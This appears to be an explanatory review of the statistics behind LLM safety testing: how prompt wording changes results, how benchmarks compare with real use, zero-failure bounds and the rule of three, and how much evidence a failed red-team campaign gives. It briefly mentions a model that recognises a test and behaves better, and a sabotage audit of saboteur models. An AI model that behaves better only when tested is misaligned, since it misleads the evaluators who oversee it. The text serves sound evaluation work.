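Prompts that differ only in wording can produce different results, so similar prompts are not necessarily redundant. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested harmful requests in five wordings with the same meaning. On average, one wording exposed 53% of the unsafe behaviour that all five exposed together, and three wordings exposed 85%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused some wordings and complied with others for 38.6% of the requests.

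The percentages apply only to these five wordings, which are not a sample from any defined population, and a sixth wording might expose more. Part of the gain could also come from asking five times. Still, a filter that removes prompts with similar meanings could discard four of the five wordings and much of the evidence with them.

### Comparing items with real use

Kaur measured how similar the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are to ordinary conversations, using 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with language models. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 when compared by their words and 0.19 when compared by embeddings. Their average similarity to the real messages was less than a third as high, at 0.057 by words and 0.055 by embeddings.

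Some of this gap would appear for any test with a narrow subject. Real messages cover many subjects, from homework to recipes, so two random ones may not be very similar, and their average similarity would be a useful baseline. Kaur also compared the sets as wholes. The distances between the two benchmarks (0.014 to 0.022) were about as large as those between the benchmarks and the real messages (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that the benchmarks, even together, do not characterize real use. The same figures fit poorly with Kaur's description of the two benchmarks as partly redundant.

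Kaur also cautions that harmful requests and deliberate attacks differ from ordinary traffic, so a benchmark could be unlike ordinary messages but similar to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

Test items copied from real conversations can still misrepresent real use if the tester selects them because a model failed on them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) takes users' opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and keeps those where ChatGPT's reply broke a design requirement. The messages are authentic, but a new model's failure rate on them doesn't show how often it fails in real use.

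In the study by Williams and colleagues, all four GPT-5 models scored 0% unsafe on the extremism category of OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The test did not detect this more than fivefold increase, even though it covered extremism and its prompts came from users.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how common such requests are. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, now an old model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Requests for sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat and those about self-harm 0.05%. After multiplying, users would encounter failures on sexual content about 800 times as often as failures on self-harm. The calculation assumes that real requests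 are as likely to cause a failure as the benchmark's, and it ignores how much harm each failure does.

A random sample of real conversations has good use coverage but can miss rare categories. At the WildChat rate, a sample of 1,000 messages would have a 39% chance of including even one request about self-harm. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the rates to account for it. Their own sample excluded business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so it represents only part of how people use OpenAI's models.

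### No failures in 520 prompts

A tester sends a chatbot 520 independent requests for feedback, and the judge finds no flattery. If the chatbot's true rate of flattery is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁵²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one request in 174. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the chatbot may flatter the user in one of every 200 requests or in none.

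Kaur credits the result to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which presented the *rule of three*. Under this rule, if nothing goes wrong in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

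Kaur uses 520 because it is the size of AdvBench. A test of that size is adequate for common failures and almost useless for rare ones:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A limit of one in 174 may be good enough for flattery, but nobody would accept it for help with a weapon of mass destruction. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, but advises developers to report the limit instead of saying only that they found no harmful replies.

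In OpenAI's replay study, Williams and colleagues predicted that any new kind of misbehaviour would appear in at most 0.00286% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT replies. An audit of a much larger sample, about 700,000 replies, found none. The rule of three would give a limit of about 0.0004%, but they chose a higher one because they relied on the audit to notice a new behaviour only after ten occurrences, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds. If a behaviour occurred at a rate of 0.00286%, they would expect 20 occurrences in the sample and would see fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. The limit still depends on the audit catching every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and calculator hacking is the only real case that supports this assumption.

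### Near-copies and repeated replies

Generated prompts often come in families built from one template or one original, and each extra member of a family adds less information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With no correlation, the design effect is 1 and every item counts in full. With perfect correlation it is m, and each cluster counts as one item. For clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, it is 3.4, so 5,000 generated prompts are worth about 1,470 independent ones.

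This *effective sample size* describes the precision of an average, and Kaur warns against using it in the zero-failure formula. Doing so here would give an upper bound of 0.20%. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own failure rate. With the same cluster size and correlation, it gives a bound of about 0.12%, compared with 0.06% if all 5,000 prompts were independent.

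Kaur asks testers to report the correlation between item results, or at least an upper limit for it. Testers can't estimate it from a clean run, because every result is the same. They have to use an estimate from another model that failed some of the items, and assume that the two models' failures cluster in similar ways.

Several replies to the same prompt also form a cluster. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one reply more harmful than a standard refusal. According to Kaur, the failure rate per prompt is therefore between 0.33% and 3.09%. The rate per reply, which is what matters to users, can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

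### A failed campaign as evidence

An adaptive red team chooses each prompt after seeing the replies to earlier ones, so its prompts are not independent. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it uses. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

One trial can nevertheless be worth more than thousands of fixed prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. The second probability is above zero because even a safe model may fail occasionally, and because judges raise false alarms. If the campaign finds nothing, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

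(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

With success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, this ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. A tester who initially thought the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now put the chance that it is unsafe at 10%. Kaur measures the evidence in *bits*, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. Dividing those odds by nine takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

| Test that finds nothing | Success rate, unsafe model | Success rate, safe model | Odds of "unsafe" divided by | Bits |
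|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| One campaign | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| One campaign | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.001 per prompt | 0.0005 per prompt | 1.3 | 0.38 |

All three campaigns break an unsafe model 90% of the time, but the third breaks safe models just as often, so a clean result from it is no evidence that a model is safe. An attack success rate alone therefore doesn't show how strongly a failed attack indicates safety. At the per-prompt rates in the bottom row, a tester would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to match the best campaign.

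Kaur chose these success rates as illustrations. To estimate q₁, a tester needs a positive control (a model known to have the flaw) and must test it with a campaign that resembles the one run on the real target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists factors that can change what a red team finds, including its members, their instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. The estimate will also be too high if the real target recognises the test and behaves better, while the control does not.

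Estimating q₀ requires models known to be safe, which are harder to find, and few studies have enough models of either kind. The sabotage audit by Treutlein and colleagues, for example, had only three saboteurs and two harmless models, so picking three of the five at random would find all the saboteurs one time in ten.

Repeating a campaign may add less than Kaur's formula implies. If three campaigns with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 all find nothing, the formula treats them as independent and divides the odds of a flaw by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. But the detection rate may be 0.9 because the method always finds nine kinds of flaw out of ten and never finds the tenth, in which case all three campaigns would miss that kind. If false alarms on a safe model are still independent, the three clean results together divide the odds by only 7.3, slightly less than the 9 from a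 single clean result. Using a different method might solve this problem, but changing the random seed doesn't.

Kaur also compares a clean benchmark with a single failure. When a test of 520 prompts is used to decide whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result provides 3.78 bits of evidence and one failure provides 2.77. Kaur correctly concludes that the clean result is the stronger evidence, but this is easy to misread as meaning that one failure favours the higher rate. It also favours the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times and one with a 0.5% rate about two or three times. When the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure does favour the higher rate, and its 0.63 bits outweigh the 0.38 bits from a clean result.

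### What the bounds assume

The 0.57% limit applies only to failures the judge would catch. If the judge misses 16 of 26 failures, as the HarmBench classifier did with Llama 3 8B, the upper limit on the true failure rate after 520 prompts without a recorded failure rises to about 1.5%.

The limit also applies only to the population the tester drew the prompts from. More items from the same source would tighten the limit without making it relevant to any other use. Kaur adds that the model must have learned to avoid the harm itself, not just particular phrasings of the request. Tests with new wordings and unfamiliar kinds of attack can check this.

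Some statisticians object to using such upper bounds for decisions at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that bounds meant to be cautious can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using everything already known about the risk. Suppose a developer finds no failures of one kind in 50 prompts and 20 failures of another kind in 1,000. The upper bounds are 5.8% and 2.9%, so a developer who ranks problems by their bounds would start with the first kind, which never appeared in the tests.

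The previous model's record is one source of prior information. When Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in real use, assuming the same rates as GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as replaying conversations. The replays did better mainly where the rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is also where a prior based on the old model would be most misleading.
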